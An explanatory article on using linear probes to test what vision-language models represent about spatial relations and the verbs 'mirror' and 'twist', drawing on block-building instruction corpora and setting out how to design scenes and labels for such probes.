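# Probing what vision-language models learn about spatial relations and verbs such as "mirror" and "twist" from images of block-building tasks

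## Vision-language models, block scenes and probes: what a reader needs first

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and outputs text. For example, it might be given a picture of toy blocks on a table, each with a company's logo on it, and the instruction "mirror Nvidia with UPS". The model then outputs a position for the UPS block. That position may be right or wrong, but the output doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

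Bisk, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Interpretable Spatial Operations in a Rich 3D Blocks World*, collected this instruction from people who described building steps in their own words, and they point out that "mirror" implies an axis and a reflection. A wrong reply could mean that the model misjudged the position of the Nvidia block, that it located both blocks but didn't understand "mirror" well enough to apply it, or that it worked out the reflection but described it incorrectly. A right reply is hardly more informative, because if the mirrored position happens to lie just to the right of Nvidia, a model that treats "mirror" as "put beside" will also answer correctly.

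To probe a model, a researcher records the numbers it computes while producing an answer and trains a small, separate classifier to predict a fact about the scene from them, such as which side of the Nvidia block the UPS block is on. If the classifier succeeds on new pictures, the numbers contain that information. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for a current model with the original "mirror" and "twist" instructions. The available evidence comes from closely related tasks, mostly questions about left and right, front and behind, and near and far.

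### From picture to answer

Most vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (*Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The encoder extracts features from the image, and the projector converts them into the format the language model works with. The language model then processes the converted features along with the text and generates the reply.

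In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models used in many probing studies, the encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. The projector then compresses every 2×2 group of these vectors into one, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which calls the projector the merger. Each resulting vector is an image token, which represents one larger patch of the picture inside the language model. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) gives the size of this larger patch as 32×32 pixels. A picture 768 pixels on a side therefore becomes 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens, and a block 100 pixels across covers about ten of them.

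Not every model follows this plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter version that has no vision encoder and instead uses a single matrix multiplication to turn raw 48×48-pixel patches into vectors for the language model. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to predict which of two objects is closer to the camera, where guessing scores 50%. At the point where image tokens enter the language model, the probe reached 99.7% on Qwen3-VL-8B but only 66.0% on the Gemma model. One processing step later, the Gemma figure was also close to the maximum, so a probe that fails at one point in a model may succeed at a later one.

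The question takes a simpler route. The model splits it into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector as well. The ones that spell a block's name, such as "UPS", are its name tokens. Image tokens and text tokens then form one sequence, and this sequence passes through the language model's layers, a stack of a few dozen processing steps. Each layer recomputes the vector of every token, drawing on the vectors of that token and of tokens earlier in the sequence. (Qwen3-VL adds a complication: features from three depths of the vision encoder go directly into the first three layers, so visual information enters more than once.)

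Information flows only forwards along the sequence, so an image token that comes before the question cannot contain anything about the question. If the picture comes first, the word "mirror" has no effect on the image tokens, however well the model handles the verb. Only the last input token, or answer token, can draw on the entire picture and the entire question, and the model produces its answer from there. For this reason, *SpatialProbe* (2026) put the description of what was being asked about before the image when reading from an object's image tokens.

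An activation, which many papers call a hidden state, is the list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) gives the dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B as 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. For a picture that came to 576 image tokens, that model would compute about 75 million numbers, not counting those for the text. None of them has a label such as "UPS is to the left", so researchers need a tool to find that information.

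### What a linear probe computes

The usual tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier or regressor that researchers train on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a choice among several classes its rule is:

predicted class = the largest entry of *W***h** + **b**

Here **h** is the activation, and *W* and **b** contain the numbers that training adjusts. With four possible relations (left, right, in front, behind), *W* has four rows, one per relation. The probe multiplies each row by **h**, number by number, adds up the products and adds the matching entry of **b**. This gives four scores, and the probe predicts the relation with the highest score. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 16,388 learned values, compared with billions in the model. When the property is a quantity, such as a block's distance from the camera, *W* has one row and the resulting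 score is the prediction.

These probes are deliberately simple, because a weighted sum can pick out information that is already in a convenient form but can do little spatial reasoning of its own. If such a probe succeeds on test cases, the information is "linearly decodable", the term used in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). Failure is harder to interpret. The model may hold the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or the researcher may have probed for the wrong thing. For example, Zou and Marttinen found that probes at the answer token could barely distinguish which object was closer, yet on the same activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe for the letter of the correct option (A or B) peaked at 91.3%.

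Researchers fit a probe on one set of examples, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set. They need the separate test set because each activation contains thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples to fit, so some choice of *W* and **b** will reproduce almost any set of labels, even random ones. Cui and colleagues trained probes on 90 images to predict an object's place in a row of three and tested them on 30 others, with nearly perfect accuracy.

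How good a probe's score is depends on the chance level, the score that guessing would get on average. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered 500 scenes of two objects, such as a sphere and a cube. Each scene has four versions, with one object to the left of the other, to its right, in front of it or behind it, while the camera, the lighting and the distance between the objects stay the same. The resulting 2,000 images include 500 for each relation, so the chance level is 25%.

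One quarter is the right baseline only because the four answers are equally common. Ma and colleagues also used a public set of questions about photographs, which they cut down to the same four relations. In that set, "right" was the answer to 314 of the 782 questions and "front" to 42, so a probe that always predicted "right" would score 40%. Ma and colleagues kept the training and test scenes separate. If two versions of a matched scene had gone into the training set and the other two into the test set, the probe would have been tested on familiar scenes, and its score would have been a weaker measure of its accuracy on new ones.

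### Decodable, used, competent

The claim that a model "understands" left and right, which a high probe score can seem to support, combines three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A property is decodable when a probe can predict it from activations on unseen cases better than chance and better than the probe's controls. Controls are comparison probes that should fail, such as one with shuffled labels. The model uses a property when changing its representation of that property changes the answer accordingly. The model is competent at a task when it answers correctly, including on items where a shortcut would lead to the wrong answer.

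A probe can show that information is decodable from a model's activations without showing that the model uses it. The relation between two blocks is visible in the image, so we should expect some trace of it in the activations, whether or not later layers use that trace. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about hazards on construction sites, treats probe accuracy as evidence that information is available and tests use separately by intervening on the model. Cui and colleagues intervene by replacing activations from one input with those from another and checking whether the answer changes to match.

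Researchers do not agree on what "competence" means. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, use it for the mechanisms and knowledge inside a model, which may go beyond anything its output shows. By that definition, a successful probe is already a sign of competence. A stricter definition requires competence to show in the model's answers. The stricter definition is safer for "mirror" and "twist", because a probe can succeed on questions that the model gets wrong.

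Ma and colleagues found 55 situations, across seven models, in which a model always correctly identified whether an object was to the left or right of another, in either order of the options, but failed once a third option such as "behind" was added. With the third option present, the models answered correctly in every ordering of the options for only about 2% of the pictures. The researchers then trained a four-way probe on the answer token, using questions the models had answered correctly, and applied it to the errors from other scenes. It recovered the true relation 99.8% of the time. When they replaced the picture with a blank one and kept the wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 13.7%, below chance, so it was not getting the answer from the text of the question.

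In these 55 cases, the relation was decodable, but the model did poorly on the three-option question because of the words it was offered. The spatial word, as the third option, lowered accuracy by an average of 97.8 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for an irrelevant word such as "violin". Ma and colleagues chose these cases because they were extreme, so the results show that a model can fail the question even when the relation is decodable, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

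Zou and Marttinen found a similar gap between what a probe can decode and what the model answers, without selecting for failures. They rendered scenes in which the closer object sits higher in the picture, the reverse of most photographs. Qwen3-VL-8B named the closer object in 42.8% of them, which is below chance, while a probe on the two objects' image tokens was right in 99.0%. Strengthening the signal the probe had found raised the model's accuracy to 71.4%, so that signal does influence the answer. A comparable edit to Gemma 4's 12B model raised accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. The same kind of property can therefore be decodable in two models but affect their answers to very different degrees.

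### Why blocks, and why open models

Photographs are poorly suited to this work because too many of their features are correlated. In 85.3% of the depth questions that Dan took from CV-Bench, a public benchmark of photographs, the object lower in the frame was also the closer one, so a model or a probe could score well by checking which object is lower in the picture. Block scenes avoid this problem. Whoever builds or renders the scene knows the exact position of every block, so the labels need no human judgement, and can move one block while keeping everything else in place. Cui and colleagues consider such control necessary for causal tests, which need pairs of inputs that "differ in exactly one factor". For the opening example, that might mean two pictures that are identical except for the position of UPS, which is at Nvidia's mirror position in one and merely next to Nvidia in the other.

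Block scenes differ from ordinary images, so a result on them is not established for other images until someone repeats it there. Zou and Marttinen saw the same pull towards misleading cues in photographs as in their renders, but the effect was smaller in photographs, and so were the gains from strengthening the signal.

Probing also limits researchers to models with open weights, because they need access to the activations. A model has open weights when its developer has published its learned parameters for anyone to run. The toolkit by Sheta and colleagues records the output of any layer in 16 open models and more than 30 variants of them. The companies behind the strongest closed models offer no such access. Dan could therefore test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash only through their answers, and used two small Qwen3-VL models to see what happens inside.

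Dan's figures show a drawback of that substitution. Given the objects' coordinates as text, with no picture, and an exact definition of each relation, the three closed models judged 99 to 100% of true-or-false statements correctly. The two Qwen models scored 53% and 54%, where guessing would score 50%. The Qwen models' activations can show that information from the picture reaches a language model, but they are a weak guide to how a model that can reason about spatial relations uses that information.

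## Choosing the block task: the instructions in which people say "mirror" and "twist"

A study probing "mirror" and "twist" needs block scenes and instructions in which people used these verbs without being told to. AI researchers have long studied instructions about blocks, but these verbs appeared in the data only when researchers let people build freely in three dimensions.

### From SHRDLU to crowdsourced instructions

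Winograd's (1971) *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks in response to typed English commands. It also answered questions about the scene and asked for clarification when it could not interpret a sentence. About 50 words were enough to describe every object and location in its world. In a 1991 interview, Winograd recalled working through the program's sample dialogue line by line, without trying to make something other people could use. SHRDLU therefore shows how one programmer defined words such as "on top of", but not which words people choose when they describe a building step.

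Bisk, Yuret and Marcu (2016) first collected the instructions in *Natural Language Communication with Robots*. They shrank images of handwritten digits until each had at most 20 filled pixels, then replaced each filled pixel with a block. Next, they scrambled the blocks one at a time. Reversing the scrambling gives a sequence of single moves that draws the digit. For each move, three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the board before and after, and each wrote three instructions that would get another person to make the change. This produced 16,767 instructions for 100 drawings, half with company logos on the blocks and half with numbers.

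Workers could word their instructions however they liked, and one told the listener to lift the Adidas block with a plunger. But the blocks stayed square to the board and almost always flat on it, so the most common relation words were words like "left", "above" and "between". One of the 2016 models reduced every instruction to a block to move, a reference block and one of nine positions (eight compass directions or on top). It chose the correct block to move 98% of the time, the correct reference block 92% of the time and the correct direction 78% of the time. Its placements were off by 0.98 block lengths on average, compared with 0.53 for people. A scheme like this can't represent "mirror", which needs an axis as well as a reference block.

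The same paper introduced a smaller set of 3,573 instructions for blocks with no markings. People had to identify these blocks by location, as in "the block closest to the top left corner", and their instructions were about 50% longer than those for marked blocks. The best model missed the target by 3.70 block lengths on average, compared with 1.39 for people. Most later tests of whether models understand block instructions use these blank blocks.

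### What the 2018 corpus added

The corpus with "mirror" and "twist" came next, in a paper published online in 2017 and in conference proceedings in 2018. Bisk and colleagues asked people around their lab, and those people's children, to build whatever they liked in the simulator, in three dimensions and with rotated blocks. This produced 100 configurations of five to twenty steps each, including an elephant with a curved trunk. Crowdworkers wrote nine instructions per step, 12,975 in all. The instructions average 18.0 words and punctuation marks, up from 15.4 in the 2016 corpus.

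The most common new relation words include "degrees", "rotate", "clockwise", "layer", "mirror", "arch", "twist" and "balance", but the paper gives no counts for them. None of the instructions it prints contains "twist", and its printed examples of turning a block use "rotate" or "spin". At nine instructions per step, the corpus has roughly 1,440 steps, so anyone planning a probe should first count how many of them have at least one instruction containing "mirror" or "twist". If the number is small, the corpus can still show how people use the verbs, but the probe's training set will have to come from generated scenes.

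Positions in the 2018 corpus are real numbers instead of grid cells, which changes what a word like "right" means. On a grid, "right" can mean a fixed offset of one cell. In one of the new scenes, McDonald's is to the right of Adidas and SRI is to the right of Heineken, but the distances differ. Bisk and colleagues point out that the listener can tell from the word "mirroring" which distance the speaker means.

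The released data also contain each block's exact orientation, so a researcher can render the scenes as pictures for a vision-language model. Builders sometimes bumped a neighbouring block, so Bisk and colleagues scored only the block that moved furthest. A label computed from every difference between two scenes would include the bumps. They also relaxed the physics during building, because volunteers gave up too often with it on. An intermediate scene can therefore show a block that would fall in reality because the builder doesn't add its counterweight until the next step.

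Of the 100 configurations, 70 are for training, 20 for testing and 10 for development. Because the split is by configuration, the nine instructions for each step are in the same set, so a probe can use the same split.

### One placement, nine instructions

Bisk and colleagues print all nine instructions for one step, in which the McDonald's block goes next to the Twitter block. Three people wrote three each. In one, McDonald's "mirrors Twitter across the Y-axis". Five others put it to the right of Twitter and differ mainly in the size of the gap: "1/2 block", "1/3-block's-length", "a small space", "not touching" or "just over one space". Another describes McDonald's as the bottom right corner of a square, parallel with Twitter. The remaining two describe different routes for the block, one down and to the right and the other down and to the left.

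All nine instructions refer to the same final position, so pictures of the scene before and after the move fit "mirror" and "put to the right of" equally well. If a researcher labelled this step "mirror" because one of the nine instructions contains the word, the probe would learn about the writer's word choice as well as about space. If the researcher computed the label from the coordinates, every symmetrical placement would count as mirroring, including many that nobody described that way.

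The instructions also differ in how much they leave to the listener. "1/3-block's-length to the right" contains a direction and a distance. "Mirrors Twitter across the Y-axis" contains no distance, so the listener has to decide where the axis runs, measure how far Twitter is from it and go the same distance on the other side.

Instructions for turning a block vary in a similar way. Later in the same task, the SRI block has to turn and go between the stacks. One instruction gives the angle as 45 degrees clockwise. Another gives it as "only half of one rotation", which makes sense for a cube, because it looks the same after every quarter turn. A third describes the result, with the logo facing the top right corner of the screen, and a fourth is to spin the block "slightly". The first instruction contains an explicit number that a probe for the size of the turn could find, but for the last,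 the model would have to infer the angle from the scene.

### A model with 32 readable operations

Bisk and colleagues also built a model for the corpus and designed it so that people could inspect its spatial vocabulary. The model received the instruction and a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 cells, each holding the identity of the block there, if any. The researchers gave it no images, which they thought would have made the task harder without helping with its main difficulty, the language.

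Two encoders process the instruction separately and share only their word vectors. Both are bidirectional LSTMs, an older type of neural network that processes a sentence word by word in each direction. One encoder assigns a weight to each of 20 blocks, and the other to each of 32 operations. The weights in each set are positive and add up to 1. For "put UPS to the right of Nvidia", a well-trained model would give most of the block weight to Nvidia and most of the operation weight to an operation equivalent to "right of".

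Nobody specifies what the 32 operations are. Each is a vector **m** whose numbers the model learns in training, and the model combines them according to their weights *p*:

**v** = *p*₁**m**₁ + *p*₂**m**₂ + … + *p*₃₂**m**₃₂

This choice is soft, meaning the model can blend several operations. But an extra training term penalises spread-out weights, so most of the weight usually ends up on one operation.

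The model then places **v** in every cell of the grid, multiplied by the weight of the block in that cell, with zero for empty cells. In the example, the vector is strong where Nvidia stands and close to zero elsewhere. Two convolutional layers, which recompute each cell from the cells around it, spread this information across the grid. A final layer produces an offset *d* and a confidence *c* for every cell, separately for each of the three coordinates and for the angle. The predicted *x* coordinate is

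*x* = Σ *c* × (*g* + *d*)

where *g* is the cell's own *x* coordinate and the sum runs over all cells, with the confidences adding up to 1. The prediction is thus a weighted average of one proposed position per cell. The other two coordinates work the same way, and the angle is the sum of *c* × *d*, since it has no grid coordinate.

A researcher can find out what an operation does by setting its weight to 1 and the rest to 0, putting a single block at various points on the board, and recording where the model would place the next one. This requires no separate probe, and it shows that the model uses what the researcher reads, because the operation weights are a bottleneck between the sentence and the predicted position. Current vision-language models have no such bottleneck, so researchers need both a probe and an intervention.

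Bisk and colleagues matched words to operations by looking at instructions for which the model put nearly all its weight on a single operation. Operation 8 goes with "left of" and "directly west of", operation 21 with "to the right of", operation 14 with "on top of" and operation 11 with "between". Operation 23 goes with "5 block lengths above", so it differs from other "above" operations in distance. The movement an operation produces also depends on the position on the board. Many operations produce smaller movements near the edge, and nearly all of them point back towards the centre in the bottom right corner.

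The published table has phrases for about 20 of the 32 operations. All of them describe placements, and none contains "mirror", "twist" or "rotate". The model may still have learned something about those verbs, because the table covers only common operations and confident choices, and a rare verb could be missing for either reason. The model also predicted angles well, so it must have passed on some information about turning that the table doesn't show. There is no comparable evidence for "mirror", and the published results can't rule out that the model simply treated it as "left of" or "right of".

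### How well the model did, and without pictures

On the 2018 corpus, the model chose the correct block to move in 91.3% of cases, and its placements were off by 1.15 block lengths on average. When Bisk and colleagues trained and tested the same design on the 2016 corpus, the figures were 97.5% and 0.80. An average error of more than a block is too coarse to tell us much about "mirror", since the two gaps in the McDonald's example, a third of a block and half a block, differ by only a sixth of a block.

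The rotation results look much stronger, with 1,374 of 1,491 validation predictions within 2 degrees of the correct angle. However, only 46% of the 1,491 cases required a rotation, so a model that never rotated a block would be right in the other 54%. Even if all 117 errors were among the roughly 686 cases that required a rotation, the model got at least 83% of those right, which is still a good result. Most errors were on instructions that leave the rotation implicit, such as "take toyota and place it on top of sri", where people assume the upper block will line up with the lower one.

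The model's largest placement errors involved groups of blocks. It was off by 4.8 block lengths when starting a fourth tower at an equal distance from the others, by 5.2 when placing SRI "in the middle of the 4 stacks", and by 6.4 when the target was a position in "the emerging 3x3 grid". In each case the listener has to treat several blocks as one object, and sometimes to picture that object before it is finished. "Mirror Nvidia with UPS" is similar, since the full instruction is to place the UPS block on a new fourth tower.

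All these results come from a model that was given the location and identity of every block. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, show how much harder the task was for models of that period when they had to work from an image. They used the 2016 instructions with labelled blocks and gave their model a picture of the board from above. The model moved blocks in small steps and had to decide when to stop. It finished 3.78 block lengths from the goal on average, compared with 6.23 for doing nothing. Part of that error arose because the model often got close to the goal and then failed to stop. A simpler version that used a perfect planner instead of moving step by step had an error of 2.78 on the development set. The 2016 corpus has no rotations, so this experiment provides no evidence about "twist".

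### Understanding or overfitting

A model can have a low average error even if it has learned accidental patterns in a small dataset. Dan, Zhou and Roth (2021), in *Generalization in Instruction Following Systems*, tested for this by changing the test items in ways that should not affect a model that understands them. They used the 2016 blank-block set, not the 2018 corpus, and one of their two models was the design that Tan and Bansal (2018) had introduced for that set in *Source-Target Inference Models for Spatial Instruction Understanding*. Tan and Bansal's model chose the correct block to move 56.8% of the time, up from 10.0%, but it still failed on descriptions of shapes such as "backwards L".

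The version that Dan and colleagues trained was 48.9% accurate on the original items. They then counted an item as correct only if the model chose the right block both before and after the change.

| Change to the item | Correct on both versions | Same, after training on such changes |
|---|---|---|
| Different order in the list of blocks | 42.3% | 44.1% |
| Synonyms in the instruction | 39.0% | 42.1% |
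| Mirror image of the board, with "left" and "right" swapped | 28.1% | 35.4% |
| Tiny shifts in block positions | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Up to three irrelevant blocks removed | 6.1% | 16.3% |

The figures for synonyms, shifts and removed blocks are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the variant that most reduced the model's performance. The mirror test has only one variant per item, so its result is easier to interpret. The model failed on the mirror image of about 43% of the items it had originally got right, whereas a model with a general grasp of left and right should have failed on very few. The test concerns the words "left" and "right", not the verb "mirror", because the researchers reflected the board themselves.

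Simple instructions were a problem too. Dan, Han and Roth (2021), in *Compositional Data and Task Augmentation for Instruction Following*, generated 1,000 instructions with a single spatial idea, such as moving the block in the northwest corner to the centre. A model trained on the real blank-block instructions located the block to move with an average error of 3.10 block lengths, only slightly better than its 3.47 on the real instructions, which are much more complicated. Also training the model to name the correct quarter of the board reduced its error on the simple instructions to 2.89.

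These were small networks that learned from about 2,500 instructions and received coordinates as input, so their failures may not carry over to current vision-language models, but the same tests can still be used. If a probe can decode "left of" from a picture of blocks, a researcher can remove an irrelevant block from the far side of the table, or reflect the whole scene, and check whether the probe still works.

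### Newer block datasets

Several newer datasets could take over part of the 2018 corpus's role, but none of those below could simply replace it. The closest in language comes from HEXAGONS, a drawing game. *Draw Me a Flower* (Lachmy, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to study abstract instructions. People described how to colour a flat board of 180 hexagonal tiles, and the researchers designed some of the target pictures to elicit talk of reflection and rotation without asking for it. The dataset contains 4,177 instructions, each with the resulting board. But the tiles have no height and can't turn, so "twist" could only apply to a pattern of tiles.

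More recent models handle HEXAGONS fairly well. *From Abstraction to Action* (Lisha and Tsarfaty, 2026) scored them by the overlap between the tiles they coloured and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and people score 0.82. When the models listed the tiles directly, GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75. When they could write programs with a library of 41 predefined operations, including geometric transformations, the scores rose to 0.83 and 0.85. This suggests that part of the difficulty is carrying out an operation after identifying it. However, the library also contains shapes and spatial queries, so the gain can't be attributed to reflection and rotation alone. The main experiments used only text, and showing the board after each instruction made the direct answers much worse.

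One three-dimensional building task with human language is set in the video game Minecraft. An "architect" who can see the target structure instructs a "builder" who can't. In *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents* (2024), language models played both roles. The blocks sit on a regular grid, so the task lacks the fine distances and angles that made people say "mirror" and "twist" in the 2018 corpus. Collections of toy-brick models are far larger. *DailyBrick* (2026) uses 358,775 models with text descriptions, but a builder can't learn how to place the next brick from a description of a whole model.

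Other sets have pictures suited to probing but no instructions from people. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) uses rendered towers of two to four coloured cubes, all seen from the same camera angle, and the model must give the distance to move one cube. The towers are a good source of simple scenes with an exact correct action. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) comes with public code that generates pairs of block-structure images to test whether a vision model can tell a rotated structure from a mirrored one. It leaves out structures that are their own mirror image, because the question would have no answer for them.

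*SpatialBlock* (Ryu, Kim and Yang, 2026) provides the most directly useful set for testing rotation in a complete vision-language model. The set, SpatialBlock-15k, has 15,000 generated problems, a third of them about how a block structure looks after it rotates or the viewpoint changes. On the 600 test questions, which cover all three problem types, GPT-5 scored 43.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3%. Training on the set raised the score of the open model Qwen3-VL-4B from 17.0% to 95.7%. The same training raised its score on MindCube, a separate test of spatial reasoning, from 26.2% to 51.3%, but made almost no difference on another, MMSI-Bench (27.1% before and 27.8% after). A researcher could probe this model before and after training to see whether the training changed what it represents about rotation or only how it answers this kind of question.

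## Designing the images and labels: relations, twists and mirrorings a probe can tell apart

With any block dataset, a researcher has to define "twist" and "mirror" before rendering images, because people use both verbs loosely and many scenes fit either one. Defining each verb as an operation on coordinates makes its meaning precise and lets the researcher identify scenes that fit only one.

### What each verb does to the coordinates

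Seen from above, a block has a position **p** = (*x*, *y*) on the table and a heading θ, the direction in which its logo points. A twist by an angle *d* about the vertical axis through a block's centre leaves the block where it is and changes its heading:

θ → θ + *d*

When a group of blocks twists about a point **c**, each block's heading changes by *d* and its position rotates around **c** by the same angle. Positive angles are anticlockwise, so "45 degrees clockwise" means *d* = −45°.

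A mirroring needs a line. If the line passes through **c**, and **n** is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, then

**p** → **p** − 2((**p** − **c**)·**n**)**n**

The term (**p** − **c**)·**n** is the block's distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Subtracting it twice puts the block at the same distance on the opposite side.

Suppose a structure has its middle at *x* = 0, and Nvidia stands at (−1.5, 0.4), in block lengths. With **c** = (0, 0) and **n** = (1, 0), the distance is −1.5 and the mirrored position is (1.5, 0.4). A model that treats "mirror" as "put one block length to the right of" would choose (−0.5, 0.4), so this scene distinguishes the two meanings. If Nvidia stood at (−0.5, 0.4), the scene could not distinguish them, because both would give (0.5, 0.4).

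Mirroring in this line also turns a heading θ into 180° − θ. A real block can be turned to the mirrored heading, but its lettering still reads the right way round. Flipping the image file makes the logos come out backwards, and a probe could detect that instead of the mirrored arrangement. Moving the blocks and rendering the scene again is safer. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* mirrored only the pieces of fruit in its tabletop scenes and left the table as it was.

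### Why two blocks are too few

Twists and mirrorings differ in what they do to handedness, the property of an arrangement that a reflection reverses and a rotation preserves. Three labelled blocks are enough to have it. Put A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (0, 1), and calculate

*s* = (*x*_B − *x*_A)(*y*_C − *y*_A) − (*x*_C − *x*_A)(*y*_B − *y*_A)

This gives 2 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 2. The size of *s* is twice the area of the triangle, and its sign is positive when the route from A to B to C runs anticlockwise. Mirroring *x* moves B to (−2, 0) and leaves the others in place, so *s* becomes −2. A quarter turn anticlockwise about A moves B to (0, 2) and C to (−1, 0), and *s* is still 2.

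Two positions have no handedness, so they can't show whether a move was a reflection or a rotation. If the UPS block moves from the right of the Nvidia block to the same distance on its left, the move could be a reflection or a half-turn about Nvidia. The same is true of any two positions, because some combination of a turn and a shift always produces their mirror image. Visible headings can distinguish a reflection from a turn, but only if the mirrored blocks are also given mirrored headings.

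Three unmarked blocks have the same problem when their layout is symmetric. An L with equal arms, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), looks the same after mirroring *x* as after a quarter turn. Labelling the blocks solves this unless they are in a straight line, because *s* is then zero.

"Mirror Nvidia with UPS" names only two blocks, so the mirror line has to come from the rest of the structure. A test scene therefore needs a structure with a visible middle, and Nvidia must be placed so that its mirrored position isn't also next to it.

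### Why a linear probe can miss handedness

A linear probe trained on scenes labelled by the sign of *s* could fail to predict that sign even if the model has recorded every block's position. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models and found that the activation at an object's name token changes roughly linearly with the object's place in the picture. If the activations held the positions in exactly linear form and no other spatial information, the positions would determine the handedness, but no linear probe could classify it perfectly.

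To prove this, measure positions from the centre of the table and collect the six coordinates of A, B and C in a list **q**. If the activations depend linearly on **q**, so does the probe's score, apart from a constant:

score = *k* + **a**·**q**

Here **a** is a list of six weights. Rotating the whole scene 180° about the centre of the table changes the sign of every coordinate, so the score becomes *k* − **a**·**q**. The handedness stays the same, because each term of *s* is a product of two differences and both change sign.

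A perfect probe gives positive scores to all scenes with positive *s*, so such a scene and its half-turn must both score above zero. Their scores add up to 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. By the same reasoning, the scenes with negative *s* require *k* to be negative, but *k* is a constant and cannot be both.

The proof applies only if the dataset contains the half-turn of every scene, so a researcher should include these half-turns. When *k* is positive, at least one scene in every pair gets a positive score, so the probe misclassifies at least half of the scenes with negative *s*. If the two classes are the same size, the highest possible accuracy is 75%, which is still well above the 50% expected by chance.

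A score of 75% or less is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. The activations may contain all the coordinates, but these would have to be multiplied together, which a linear probe can't do. The researcher can check this by training one probe for each coordinate and calculating *s* from their predictions. A score reliably above 75% on new scenes shows that the activations contain more than a linear record of the positions.

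That could still be something less interesting than handedness, such as a nonlinear record of each block's position. A second set of scenes can rule this out by placing A, B and C on three fixed spots on the table in all six possible ways. Three of these arrangements run anticlockwise and three clockwise, and within each group of three, every block stands on every spot exactly once. If the probe's score is a sum of separate contributions from the three blocks, the scores in each group add up to the same total, however complicated the contributions are, so the probe has to get at least one of the six wrong. If it gets all six right, for many sets of spots, the activations must contain something that depends on the blocks jointly.

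### What a flat picture loses

A block can appear high up in a picture because it is far away or because it sits on top of other blocks. If the camera is ten block lengths above the table, the base of a block on the table 20 block lengths away appears at the same height in the picture as the base of a block 16 away that rests on a stack of two. The nearer block looks 25% larger, however, and its supports may be visible.

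*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models tend to treat "higher in the picture" as "further away". On depth questions from EmbSpatial-Bench, a public set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-235B was right 73.3% of the time when the further object was higher in the picture and 41.7% when it was lower. A depth probe trained on ordinary tabletop scenes could learn the same association.

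To separate depth from height in the picture, Min and colleagues rendered a corridor with objects on its floor, walls and ceiling. They kept two objects at fixed depths and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor. Across the resulting 256 combinations, height in the picture varies while the depth order stays the same. In a block scene, towers can separate the two in a similar way, by raising the nearer block above the further one in half of the pictures. A camera directly overhead would avoid the confusion, but it would hide the height of the stacks and all the blocks underneath.

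Labels for scenes with hidden blocks need a rule for whether to include those blocks. Some of the problems by Ryu and colleagues require the solver to infer hidden blocks from the visible ones they support. If a probe recovers such a block, the model may have inferred it, or the training scenes may have made it easy to guess, so scenes with hidden blocks are best scored separately. Dan had a related problem when building scenes in which touching objects don't look as if they touch. The only way to do this was to hide the point of contact behind a third object, so a model's errors on these scenes could come from either the misleading appearance or the obstructed view.

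A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so if a researcher labels one picture 0° and an identical one 90°, no probe can tell them apart. Logos on the cube solve this if the camera can see them. In some of their rotation problems, Ryu and colleagues instead gave one block in the structure its own colour so that a solver could track it through the turn.

Even with marked blocks, a heading is hard to predict as a single number, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction. Bisk and colleagues measure the error between a predicted angle *p* and the true angle *g* as atan2(sin(*p* − *g*), cos(*p* − *g*)), which makes the difference here 2°. Probes usually avoid this problem by predicting the sine and cosine of the angle separately. For plain cubes, the right targets are sin 4θ and cos 4θ, since both repeat every 90°. Mirroring changes how a plain cube looks if it starts at 20°,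 because its heading becomes equivalent to 70°, but not if it starts at 0° or 45°.

### One picture, two pictures, or a picture and a description

A single picture shows how the blocks are arranged, so it can support labels such as "left of", "between" or the sign of *s*. Showing whether they got there by a twist or a mirroring requires pictures from both before and after the move.

Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper used such pairs to study rotation in *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (2026). They showed two models an original picture and a rotated version, and trained linear regressors on the vision encoder's output to predict the sine and cosine of the angle. The average error was below 3 degrees for every set of pictures. The models' own answers were far less accurate. For one picture of a dog, LLaVA-OneVision answered 90° for 149 of the 180 angles.

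The regressors' test was easy, however. Each set contained one picture turned in steps of one degree, and the researchers randomly split the turned pictures into 80% for training and 20% for testing. A test angle of 57° would usually have had 56° or 58° in the training set. The original picture was also the same throughout a set, so the turned picture alone determined the angle. The result shows that the encoder preserves orientation, but not that anything in the model compares two pictures. *SpatialProbe* deals with this by subtracting the accuracy of a probe that gets only one of the two pictures.

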